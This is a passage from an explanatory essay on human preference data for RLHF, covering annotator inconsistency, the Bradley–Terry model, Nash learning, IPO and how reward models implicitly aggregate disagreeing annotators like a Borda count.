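The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about that content. All 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, came out as non-attitudes, and the researchers present this as support for their categories. They concede that they could not observe what annotators were thinking and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

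Some annotators may have had reasons that the table doesn't show. One gave a polite reply to a thank-you message 100 points one time and 50 another. The appendix describes PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so she may have given the higher score the first time because the advice she was thanking the chatbot for was better.

The cases also fit the paper's larger argument less well than they first seem to. Ghafouri and colleagues say these failures are common in judgments about values, which matter most for alignment. But only four of the 44 cases were about contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. All 25 non-attitudes involved either factual questions or generic exchanges such as greetings, where developers could probably tolerate some noise.

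### The same request in other words

If an annotator judges what a prompt asks for, rewording the prompt should not change her score much. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. These pairs were about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, and the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Of the 281 pairs of scores, 70.8 per cent differed by 15 points or less, 12.5 per cent by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7 per cent by more than 30. One person gave one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. The researchers interpret these large differences as constructed preferences, triggered by whichever words stood out.

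A single researcher decided whether the versions are equivalent, and that judgment is open to dispute. One version of the app question specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". For another pair, about self-injury, the same researcher treated a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason to expect a lower score. By that standard, the two app questions also differ.

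In the reactor pair, one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output. Annotators as a group scored the first about 15 points higher. Someone who knows little about reactors may take the second for an ordinary engineering question, in which case the difference in scores reflects a lack of knowledge rather than unstable preferences. The Goldman Sachs questions are easier to accept as equivalent in harm, and only 5 per cent of annotators gave them scores more than 30 points apart. But almost everyone found both questions harmless, so the scores had little room to differ.

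Differences in wording cannot so easily explain the 31 cases, out of 392, in which an annotator scored the milder of two prompts as clearly more harmful. One annotator scored a request for a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these cases as non-attitudes but allow that the annotator may have confused the ends of the scale. They also ran their own survey with rewordings, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13 per cent) shifted their scores by 15 points or more.

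### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

For 18.6 per cent of the prompts in the paper, leaving out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which did not involve asking anyone the same question twice.

Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator who had scored at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated how much her scores varied within it. They divided this by the average variation in random sets of the same size drawn from all her scores:

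inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of her scores in a random set

A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's scores for prompts on one topic, such as privacy, vary as much as her scores for prompts picked at random. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their scores typically varied less within a topic than across random prompts. The half with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between ratio and average harm score across annotators was −0.65.

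The researchers then simulated small annotation projects by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix does not give the total number of prompts, so readers cannot compare these counts with the 18.6 per cent. It also does not report results for a randomly chosen half, which would help show how many verdicts changed by chance, as five-person votes on borderline prompts sometimes do.

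The ratio is a doubtful measure of whether someone has real preferences. Privacy prompts range from trivial to serious. An annotator who scores five of them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of seriousness may be judging each one carefully, while another who gives all five 90 may be reacting to the topic. If their other scores were similar, the second annotator would get the lower ratio and count as more consistent.

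A ceiling effect could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who scores most dangerous prompts close to 100 has less room to vary than someone who scores them around 60. Dividing by each person's usual variation removes some of this effect, because an annotator who scores everything high also has low usual variation. It does not help if an annotator's scores bunch together only on the dangerous themes.

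The filtering result shows that verdicts can depend on who votes, which is unsurprising if one half is stricter than the other. It does not show that the people left out lacked preferences, since they may just be more permissive. Their age, politics, education and other recorded traits predicted their ratios poorly, so a developer could not easily screen for such people in advance.

### Replies to other explanations

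Carelessness is the obvious alternative explanation for inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items. But the paper gives no separate figures for those people, and someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 could well be moving the slider without much thought. Whether carelessness is the cause may matter little to a developer in that case, since the score is useless either way.

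Another objection is that random errors cancel out when many people answer. The authors reply that the errors are biased towards finding prompts less harmful, and their evidence for this is the ratio just described. If they are right, averaging would not remove the bias.

A more sophisticated objection is that statistical models can already allow for unreliable annotators and difficult items. The paper answers this one better. Treating non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artefacts all as amounts of noise hides what needs fixing, because a non-attitude should be thrown out, a constructed preference calls for a better question, and an artefact calls for a better form. This reply depends on being able to tell the three apart, though, and the paper acknowledges that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside.

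The authors argue that human feedback still matters in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, despite suggestions that it is becoming less important. They leave open how common these problems are in the datasets that developers actually use, and whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

### Scores and choices

All of this evidence concerns scores, but RLHF mostly uses choices. An annotator who gives A 87 points one week and 70 the next is inconsistent under the 15-point rule, but if she gives B 40 both times, she would still choose A. People also use the same scale differently, as Ziegler and colleagues found. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators used the two ends of a five-point scale for 10 per cent of items and others for as many as 81 per cent. When annotators compared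 items in pairs instead, their rankings matched the group's more closely, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. These correlations measure agreement between people rather than one person's consistency, but they suggest that some of the instability in scores comes from the scale.

An older study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), seems to show that scores and choices contradict each other. It collected both for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot of the time. It then turned the scores, from 1 to 7, into preferences by checking which response scored higher. These preferences disagreed with the choices for about 60 per cent of pairs.

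The disagreement resembles the reversals by Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, but most of it involved ties. In 45 per cent of pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent. Because 13 workers gave the scores and a different 13 made the choices, no individual contradicted herself, and the study cannot separate the effect of the question from differences between the two groups.

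The two methods agreed on only about 41 per cent of pairs, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance, given how often each produced ties and winners. Where both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that the pairs on which the methods disagreed tended to be closer in quality, so in many of these cases nobody may have had much of a preference.

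The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on a language model's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with another model's, using the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and using the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were about 4 points for the choice-trained model and about 5 for the score-trained one.

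### Asking for the same choice twice

The direct test of a choice recorded for RLHF is to show the same person the same two responses again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test like this. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent (34 of 46) for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

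These conditions were favourable, because the questions were the participants' own and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. But there were only ten participants, so the gap between "much" and "slightly" could easily be chance. Moving to "about the same" also counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer than 32 per cent.

Even a precise figure of 68 per cent for how often people repeat their choice would not show whether those choices reflect real preferences. Leaving ties aside, people would produce that figure if they had firm preferences on 36 per cent of pairs and chose at random on the rest, so that most of their choices were non-attitudes, with no preference behind them. They would also produce it if they had a real but weak preference on every pair and chose the answer they preferred 80 per cent of the time. Asking the same people about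 each pair many more times could distinguish the two cases, if they did not start to remember their answers.

The way people read may also show that a preference is weak or missing. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others about which was better. The paper interprets this as a sign of indecision. It found no general tendency to favour the first or second response.

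*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses and then explained why. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not object in 91 per cent of these cases. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

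Wu concludes that the way annotators are asked shapes the preferences that enter RLHF. The experiment gives stronger reason to doubt people's explanations than their choices. Participants could not see the two responses together on the second page, so some may have had a real preference but forgotten which response they preferred. Some explanations matched the response participants had originally chosen, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the switch.

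Wu also tested the effect of unstable choices by reversing some labels in Anthropic's comparison data before training reward models. Reversing 10 per cent at random lowered a small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores for chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved with 16 per cent of labels reversed for the small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than reversing the 30 per cent with the widest gaps. But an undecided annotator would reverse only about half of the close pairs, so this test exaggerates the harm from indecision.

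Developers can measure the stability of annotators' choices fairly inexpensively. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 15 to 20 repeats per person, a developer could identify someone who answers at random, but would still have to ask annotators what they think "helpful" means to identify someone who always takes it to mean "informative".

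## How comparisons become a single score

Suppose annotators choose the blunt response A over the gentle response B three times out of four. The reward model usually turns that rate into a score for each response with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

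### From hidden scores to choices

The derivation supposes that each response has a hidden score, r. An annotator perceives that score with some random error, ε, and picks whichever response seems better to her. She chooses A over B when

r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B)

How often this happens depends on how the errors vary. In the standard version, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, which gives a simple result:

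P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Run backwards, the formula turns a rate into a gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

A preference rate of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1, so the scores of A and B differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The Gumbel curve is used largely for convenience, since errors that follow the ordinary bell curve lead to a model with very similar predictions, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

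The formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that each annotator has fixed biases towards particular responses and would always repeat her choice, so the only randomness is in which annotator the developer draws from the pool. The same formula follows if a single annotator's perception varies from one moment to the next. A rate of 75 per cent could therefore mean that three quarters of annotators always choose A, or that every annotator chooses A three quarters of the time. Developers can't tell which, because they rarely show anyone the same pair twice.

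### Fitting the scores

The reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time, so it scores the chosen and the rejected response separately, with the same weights. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each comparison pushes the scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(gap), so a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect, and a pair it gets badly wrong has a lot. (Lambert and colleagues print the loss as log(1 + e^(chosen − rejected)), which has the sign reversed. A network trained on that version would learn to give rejected responses the higher score.)

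If many annotators compare A with B and 75 per cent pick A, the upward and downward pushes on the gap balance when σ(gap) is 0.75, which again gives a gap of ln 3. But reward models are almost never trained on that many judgments of one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. It had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 for each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it. In OpenAI's rankings, each response had between three and eight comparisons, but all came from one person at one sitting.

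The network can score responses anyway because it gives similar texts similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the differences between its scores approach the true differences. The proof assumes that true scores exist, that they change smoothly with the numerical representation of the text, and that the data rarely pair responses of very different quality. It does not establish how many comparisons are enough for a real assistant.

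### Three responses and one line

Suppose annotators also choose B over C (the response that asks a question before giving advice) 75 per cent of the time. The gap between B and C is then also ln 3, so the gap between A and C must be 2 ln 3, or ln 9. That gives odds of 9 to 1, so annotators should choose A over C 90 per cent of the time (91 per cent in Thurstone's version). The developer can make this prediction without asking anyone to compare A with C.

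Now suppose annotators do compare A with C, and choose A only 60 per cent of the time. No three scores can reproduce all three rates. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the best fit shrinks each gap between neighbouring scores to about 0.49.

| Comparison | Observed rate | Fit without A against C | Fit to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 75% | 62% |
| B over C | 75% | 75% | 62% |
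| A over C | 60% | 90% | 73% |

The second fit is off by about 13 points on every pair, but it reproduces how often each response wins overall and still ranks A first. The first fit matches its own data exactly but is off by 30 points on the pair left out of that data.

The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes this a general objection to reward models. Although a score is assigned to one response, it implicitly compares that response with the others in the training data. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the choice of pairs would not matter given enough data.

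### The assumptions one by one

A single score can combine several qualities, such as frankness, tact and accuracy, by adding them up with fixed weights. But it can't represent weights that change from one comparison to the next. An annotator may think mainly about length when comparing A with B, and mainly about tact when comparing A with C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses such shifts to explain how preferences become circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

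Transitivity comes in several strengths, and the 60 per cent in the example fails only the stronger ones. Bradley–Terry requires annotators to choose A over C exactly 90 per cent of the time. Any model with one score per response and the same kind of noise for all of them requires at least 75 per cent, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, because a larger gap in scores can't produce a weaker preference. Only a rate below 50 per cent would create a cycle, in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If annotators chose C over A 75 per cent of the time, the best fit would give all three responses the same score and predict 50 per cent for every pair, even though the actual rate was 75 per cent in each.

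The formula also assumes that the odds between A and B do not depend on which other responses are shown. But when annotators rank several responses at once, B may look more padded next to C. The problem is clearest when people pick one favourite from several. Suppose A and B are equally popular and the developer adds a near-copy of B. The usual extension of the formula gives each response a third of the picks. But people who like bluntness would presumably still pick A, so A would keep half the picks and the two gentle responses would share the other half.

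The noise is supposed to be the same for every pair, prompt and annotator. Yet two versions of A that differ by one typo are easy to compare, whereas A and C differ in almost everything. Annotators also differ in how much attention they pay. One remedy, which Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, assumes that a share α of choices is random:

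P(A chosen over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(r(A) − r(B))

If a fifth of clicks are random and the rest go to A, A wins 90 per cent of its comparisons with B. The ordinary formula gives the same scores when all the annotators are attentive and one in ten prefers B.

The chances of choosing A and choosing B add up to one, so a tie has zero probability. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators call two responses equally good, 15 per cent prefer A and 5 per cent prefer B. A developer who drops the ties records A winning 75 per cent of the remaining comparisons and trains towards a score gap of ln 3 between A and B, the same gap as if every annotator had picked a side and 75 per cent had preferred A.

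### What a score gap measures

Only differences between scores matter, so comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Zeng and colleagues point out that the scores are unique only once someone fixes the score of one response. A reply about the business plan that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem about a goldfish that scores 2. One network scores both, so the scores appear to share a scale, but no annotator compared the two.

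Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. In their experiments, this produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But the experiments used reward models in place of human annotators, and a reward model can compare any two responses by their scores. A person may reasonably find it senseless to ask whether the advice about the friend is better than the goldfish poem.

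For a given prompt, the gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistently annotators prefer one to the other, not on how much better they think it is. Suppose they compare two copies of A, one with a typo in the first line. If 99 per cent choose the clean copy, the gap is ln 99, or 4.6. If they split 60 to 40 between A and C, the gap is only 0.4, even though some of them may think the wrong response would end one of the user's friendships.

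There is a reasonable argument that annotators usually agree more when the difference between two responses matters more. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators find it harder to tell two responses apart when their true scores are close, so they make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. This is plausible when annotators share a standard and sometimes misapply it, as when they look for factual errors. It is much less plausible when the difference is obvious but unimportant, or when annotators see it clearly and want different things.

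Unanimity causes a further problem. The loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so no finite gap is large enough. When annotators judge each pair only once, every pair is unanimous. The gaps stay finite because the network also has to fit many similar pairs, some with the opposite result, and because training stops.

### How well the formula fits people

Reward models agree with human choices roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to Lambert and colleagues' summary of three major projects. That range is weak evidence for or against the Bradley–Terry model. If the formula were perfect and annotators preferred one response in every pair 75 per cent of the time, the best possible reward model would still mispredict a quarter of their choices. A better test would have the same person judge every pair among several responses many times.

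Claims about intransitivity in the RLHF literature rarely rest on a test like that. Munos and colleagues call it a longstanding research question whether individual people have non-transitive preferences, citing work going back to the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, and do not take a side. Raheja and Pochhi state as a fact that human preferences form cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, but support the claim with citations rather than an experiment on people. Cycles can also appear in pooled data when every individual is consistent, so a cycle in a dataset from many annotators is not evidence that any one of them has cyclic preferences.

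Huang and colleagues provide a rough indication of how much a reward model loses by ignoring cycles. They added a cyclic component to an ordinary reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures reward-model accuracy. The improvement they highlight, with the small model Gemma-2B-it, was 1.23 per cent. The gain should have been larger if cycles were a major source of error on that benchmark. Some of the gain may also have come from the new model's extra flexibility, since it did particularly well on items where several responses are equally good.

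Chawla and colleagues ran the strictest test of single-score models, but on the choices of language models. They had seven language models choose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly all cases, strong stochastic transitivity failed by more than any single set of scores with independent noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. With so many repeated comparisons, a test can detect failures too small to matter in practice, but a mixture of several rankings often predicted unseen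 choices better than a single ranking did.

These results matter for developers who use language models in place of annotators, but they do not show that people choose the same way. The study's only set of human judgments came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Describing those judgments with the study's mixture model took the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings. Differences between people could explain why one ranking was not enough, since the judgments came from many people.

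### Comparing two responses directly

A developer can avoid scoring responses on a single scale by training a network to read both responses and predict which one annotators would choose. Munos and colleagues call this network a preference model. It can learn preference rates of 75, 75 and 60 per cent, or a full cycle, without contradiction.

A preference model also takes more computation to use than a reward model. To rank 64 responses, a reward model computes 64 scores, whereas a preference model may need to compare all 2,016 pairs. The General Preference Model, which Huang and colleagues describe and build on, reduces this computation by giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, each response is a point on a circle, and its advantage over another is the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle then each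 beat the next about 70 per cent of the time, like rock, paper and scissors. But no fourth point on the circle can beat all three. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions solves this for only some cycles. For any fixed number of dimensions, there are cycles for which no response can beat every member. Their own model therefore adds the difference between two ordinary scores to the cyclic term.

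Dropping transitivity can make comparisons less informative, even when it requires little compute. Under Bradley–Terry, comparing A with B and B with C also provides information about how A compares with C. A fully general preference model has to learn about that third pair from direct comparisons or from its resemblance to other pairs, which is a handicap when annotators see most responses only once.

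A preference model also leaves open what to train the policy towards, since in a cycle every response loses to another. The answer Munos and colleagues propose, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and the payoff is the chance that annotators would prefer it. The goal is the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

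No other policy can beat the Nash solution more than half the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all at the same rate, the Nash solution produces each a third of the time. In an example from the paper, three responses form such a cycle, with win rates close to two thirds. A reward model gives them almost equal scores, and a policy that only maximises the score always produces whichever is slightly ahead. A tiny change in the mix of annotators can make that policy switch entirely from one response to another, while the Nash solution hardly changes.

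Munos and colleagues argue that the mixed policy better reflects the diversity of human preferences, which is true when those preferences form a cycle. But if annotators prefer one response to every alternative by 51 to 49, the Nash solution without a KL penalty produces that response every time. Even with a mixed policy, a user who asks about the business plan once gets only one of A, B or C, chosen at random. Like Bradley–Terry, Nash learning ignores how strongly people feel, and it doesn't give the developer a score for how good a response is on its own. Munos and colleagues tested it on summarisation with a language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge, so their results don't show whether people would approve of the summaries.

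### Average wins in place of scores

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes a smaller change. It addresses a problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. When a preference is unanimous, that formula makes the ideal gap between the two responses' scores infinite, and DPO can drive the rejected response's probability towards zero however large the developer sets the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that removing the reward model also removes a source of restraint on such gaps.

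IPO replaces the score with the average chance that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy, μ:

maximise the average of P(y preferred to y′), with y from π and y′ from μ, minus τ × KL(π, reference model)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. An average chance can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. The typo that 99 per cent of annotators dislike counts about 5 times as much as the 60–40 split (49 points above an even split against 10), instead of 11 times.

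*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with the ability to model non-transitive preferences. IPO accepts cyclic data, but it reduces each response to its average win rate, which depends on the opponents. With the rates from the example, if μ writes B and C equally often, A wins 67.5 per cent of the time and B 62.5, counting B against itself as even. If μ writes C nine times out of ten, B wins 72.5 per cent and A only 61.5, so the order reverses even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit with a formula for IPO's solution in which the source of the comparison responses appears separately. If the developer keeps updating μ to match the current policy, IPO becomes a form of Nash learning.

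The limited pull can also be too weak. In practice, IPO trains the policy to raise the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a fixed amount, 1/(2τ), relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can meet this target exactly and still favour the rejected response. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. If the reference model was 1,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one, the trained policy is still almost seven times more likely to do so.

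### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues defend reward models on different grounds, arguing that for many purposes a developer needs only the right order. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Changing the gaps between scores makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. In the 75, 75 and 60 example, the scores fitted to all three pairs get every rate wrong, but the highest score still goes to A, the response that wins both of its comparisons.

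By the same argument, developers don't need Bradley–Terry either. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from one response at a time, whether it had won or lost its comparison, and used the output as a score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets, often selecting the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better and were less affected by wrong labels. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong, a lower error rate than in most human data. Because reward models supplied the labels, each response had a true score by construction. The experiments therefore show that developers can do without the exact formula when a single score can represent people's preferences, but they don't test whether a single score can do so.

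The defence is weaker for training methods that use average scores, such as PPO. Suppose one policy always writes a response that scores 0, while another writes a response that scores 10 three times out of ten and one that scores −1 the rest of the time. The second policy has the higher average, 2.3 against 0, yet by the Bradley–Terry formula annotators would prefer the first policy's response 51 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues show that maximising the score and maximising the chance of being preferred can lead to different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices perfectly. If the 10 were lowered to 2, the three scores would stay in the same order, but the second policy's average would fall to −0.1, below the first's.

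## How the choices of annotators who disagree are combined

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often pick different ones. If they picked at random, they would agree 50 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The summarisation researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about 63 per cent of the time.

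We can't tell from these rates why people disagree. Suppose all annotators share one standard, and each independently misapplies it 16 per cent of the time. Two of them will agree on about 73 per cent of pairs. The agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but annotators' preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair. In the first case, a majority vote among more annotators would correct most of the errors. In the second, someone has to decide how to treat the preferences of the 16 per cent.

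### Mistakes and real differences

One way to separate annotation errors from other causes of disagreement is to read the pairs that people disagree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences* and sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: prompts that leave the task open, the style of the response, refusals, and annotation errors. Most disagreements came from causes such as open tasks and style, not from errors. They also found that standard reward models fail to account for this divergence.

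Both common causes of disagreement apply to the business-plan prompt. It doesn't say whether the friend wants a verdict or help with a decision she has already made, so annotators who make different assumptions about this will choose different responses. Some annotators also prefer blunt advice (response A) to gentle advice (response B), whatever the friend wants. Clearer instructions or a longer prompt could remove the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

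Researchers can also check whether the split follows a known difference between people. PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed, has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. In the original analysis, the ranking of the 21 chatbots depended on whose ratings were counted. Individual participants were often inconsistent, but random shifts in their scores tend to cancel out over a large group, so inconsistency alone is a poor explanation for differences between groups. However, participants mostly chose their own topics. If people in one country asked more political questions than people in another, a chatbot could rank differently in the two countries even if everyone had the same tastes.

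### A reward model as a voting rule

Most developers fit one reward model to all annotators' comparisons, which in effect combines their preferences by an unstated voting rule. Suppose 100 perfectly consistent annotators compare the three responses to the business-plan prompt. Fifty-five rank the blunt A first, the gentle B second, and C, which asks a question before advising, last. The other 45 rank B first, C second and A last.

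Suppose annotators compare three outputs, A, B and C. They prefer A to B by 55 to 45, A to C by the same margin, and B to C by 100 to 0. Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine individual preferences, call A the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the others. But if a developer uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit scores to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, B gets the highest score.

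| Pair | Annotators' choices | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The scores imply that 63 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do. The reason lies in the condition that the best-fitting scores have to meet. For each response i, the predicted wins against all its rivals j must add up to the observed wins:

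sum over j of σ(r(i) − r(j)) = sum over j of P(i chosen over j)

A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each rival, so its total on the left is higher. The scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates. A's average is 0.55 (the mean of 0.55 and 0.55), B's is 0.725 (0.45 and 1.00), and C's is 0.225 (0.45 and 0).

Ranking candidates by average win rate is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, which gives A 110 points, B 145 and C 45. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2024 that standard reward modelling follows this rule when the reward model can give each response any score. Later papers repeat the proof, including *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim and colleagues, 2025). *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero,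 Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, in which red wins although three of the five like blue best.

B owes its victory to C. If the developer removes C and asks only about A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Other changes to the set of responses matter as well:

| Responses compared | A's average | B's average | Highest score |
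|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.55 | 0.725 | B |
| A, B, C and a copy of A with a typo | 0.70 | 0.63 | A |

In the last row, everyone prefers the clean copy of A to the one with the typo, and this win lifts A above B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such clone effects among the known faults of the Borda count. In RLHF, the candidates are whatever the language model happened to write, so a model that often writes slightly worse versions of its blunt answer can help bluntness win.

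The annotators could also change the result by lying. If the 55 who like A falsely ranked C above B, the averages would be 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C, and their favourite would win. Annotators paid by the task have little reason to do this, but members of the public asked to vote on how a chatbot should behave might have a reason. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes research on methods that remove most of the gain from such lies. The paper itself studies rules under which no one can gain by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one person drawn by lot decides.

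### Whether B is the wrong winner

It isn't obvious that A should win. Everyone puts B first or second, while 45 people put A last. Suppose that those who like A value it at 1, B at v, and C at 0, while the others value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value of A is then 0.55, and that of B is 0.45 + 0.55v. B is better on average if v is above about 0.18, which means that people who like blunt advice find the gentle version more than about a fifth as good.

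If v is 0.1, A is better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule that sees only rankings can be right both times. The Borda count does well when second choices are nearly as good as first ones, and majority rule does well when they aren't. (The calculation also takes for granted that one person's 1 is worth the same as another's, which no comparison of responses can establish.)

The Borda count favors widely acceptable options, so *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that a trained model may seem like "the safe average" partly because of the loss function, and not only because the developer trained it to be safe. This is plausible for a response like B, which nobody hates. But imitating careful human writers would have the same effect, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside.

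### Consistent people, circular majorities

With three annotators, the majority's choices can form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. This happens if one annotator ranks response A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are all equal and don't reflect the two-to-one splits.

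Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this cycle to show why no scores could do better. Odds of two to one require a score gap of ln 2 between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A. These gaps add up to 3 ln 2, but for any three scores the differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero.

The likelihood of such cycles depends on the number of responses and on how people's opinions are related. If each of the six possible rankings of three responses is equally likely, the chance of a cycle stays below 9 per cent however many annotators vote. It approaches certainty only as the number of responses grows. Real opinions are less random, which usually makes cycles rarer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no response beats all the others, there must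 be a cycle. But there can also be a cycle among the remaining responses when one response does beat all the others.

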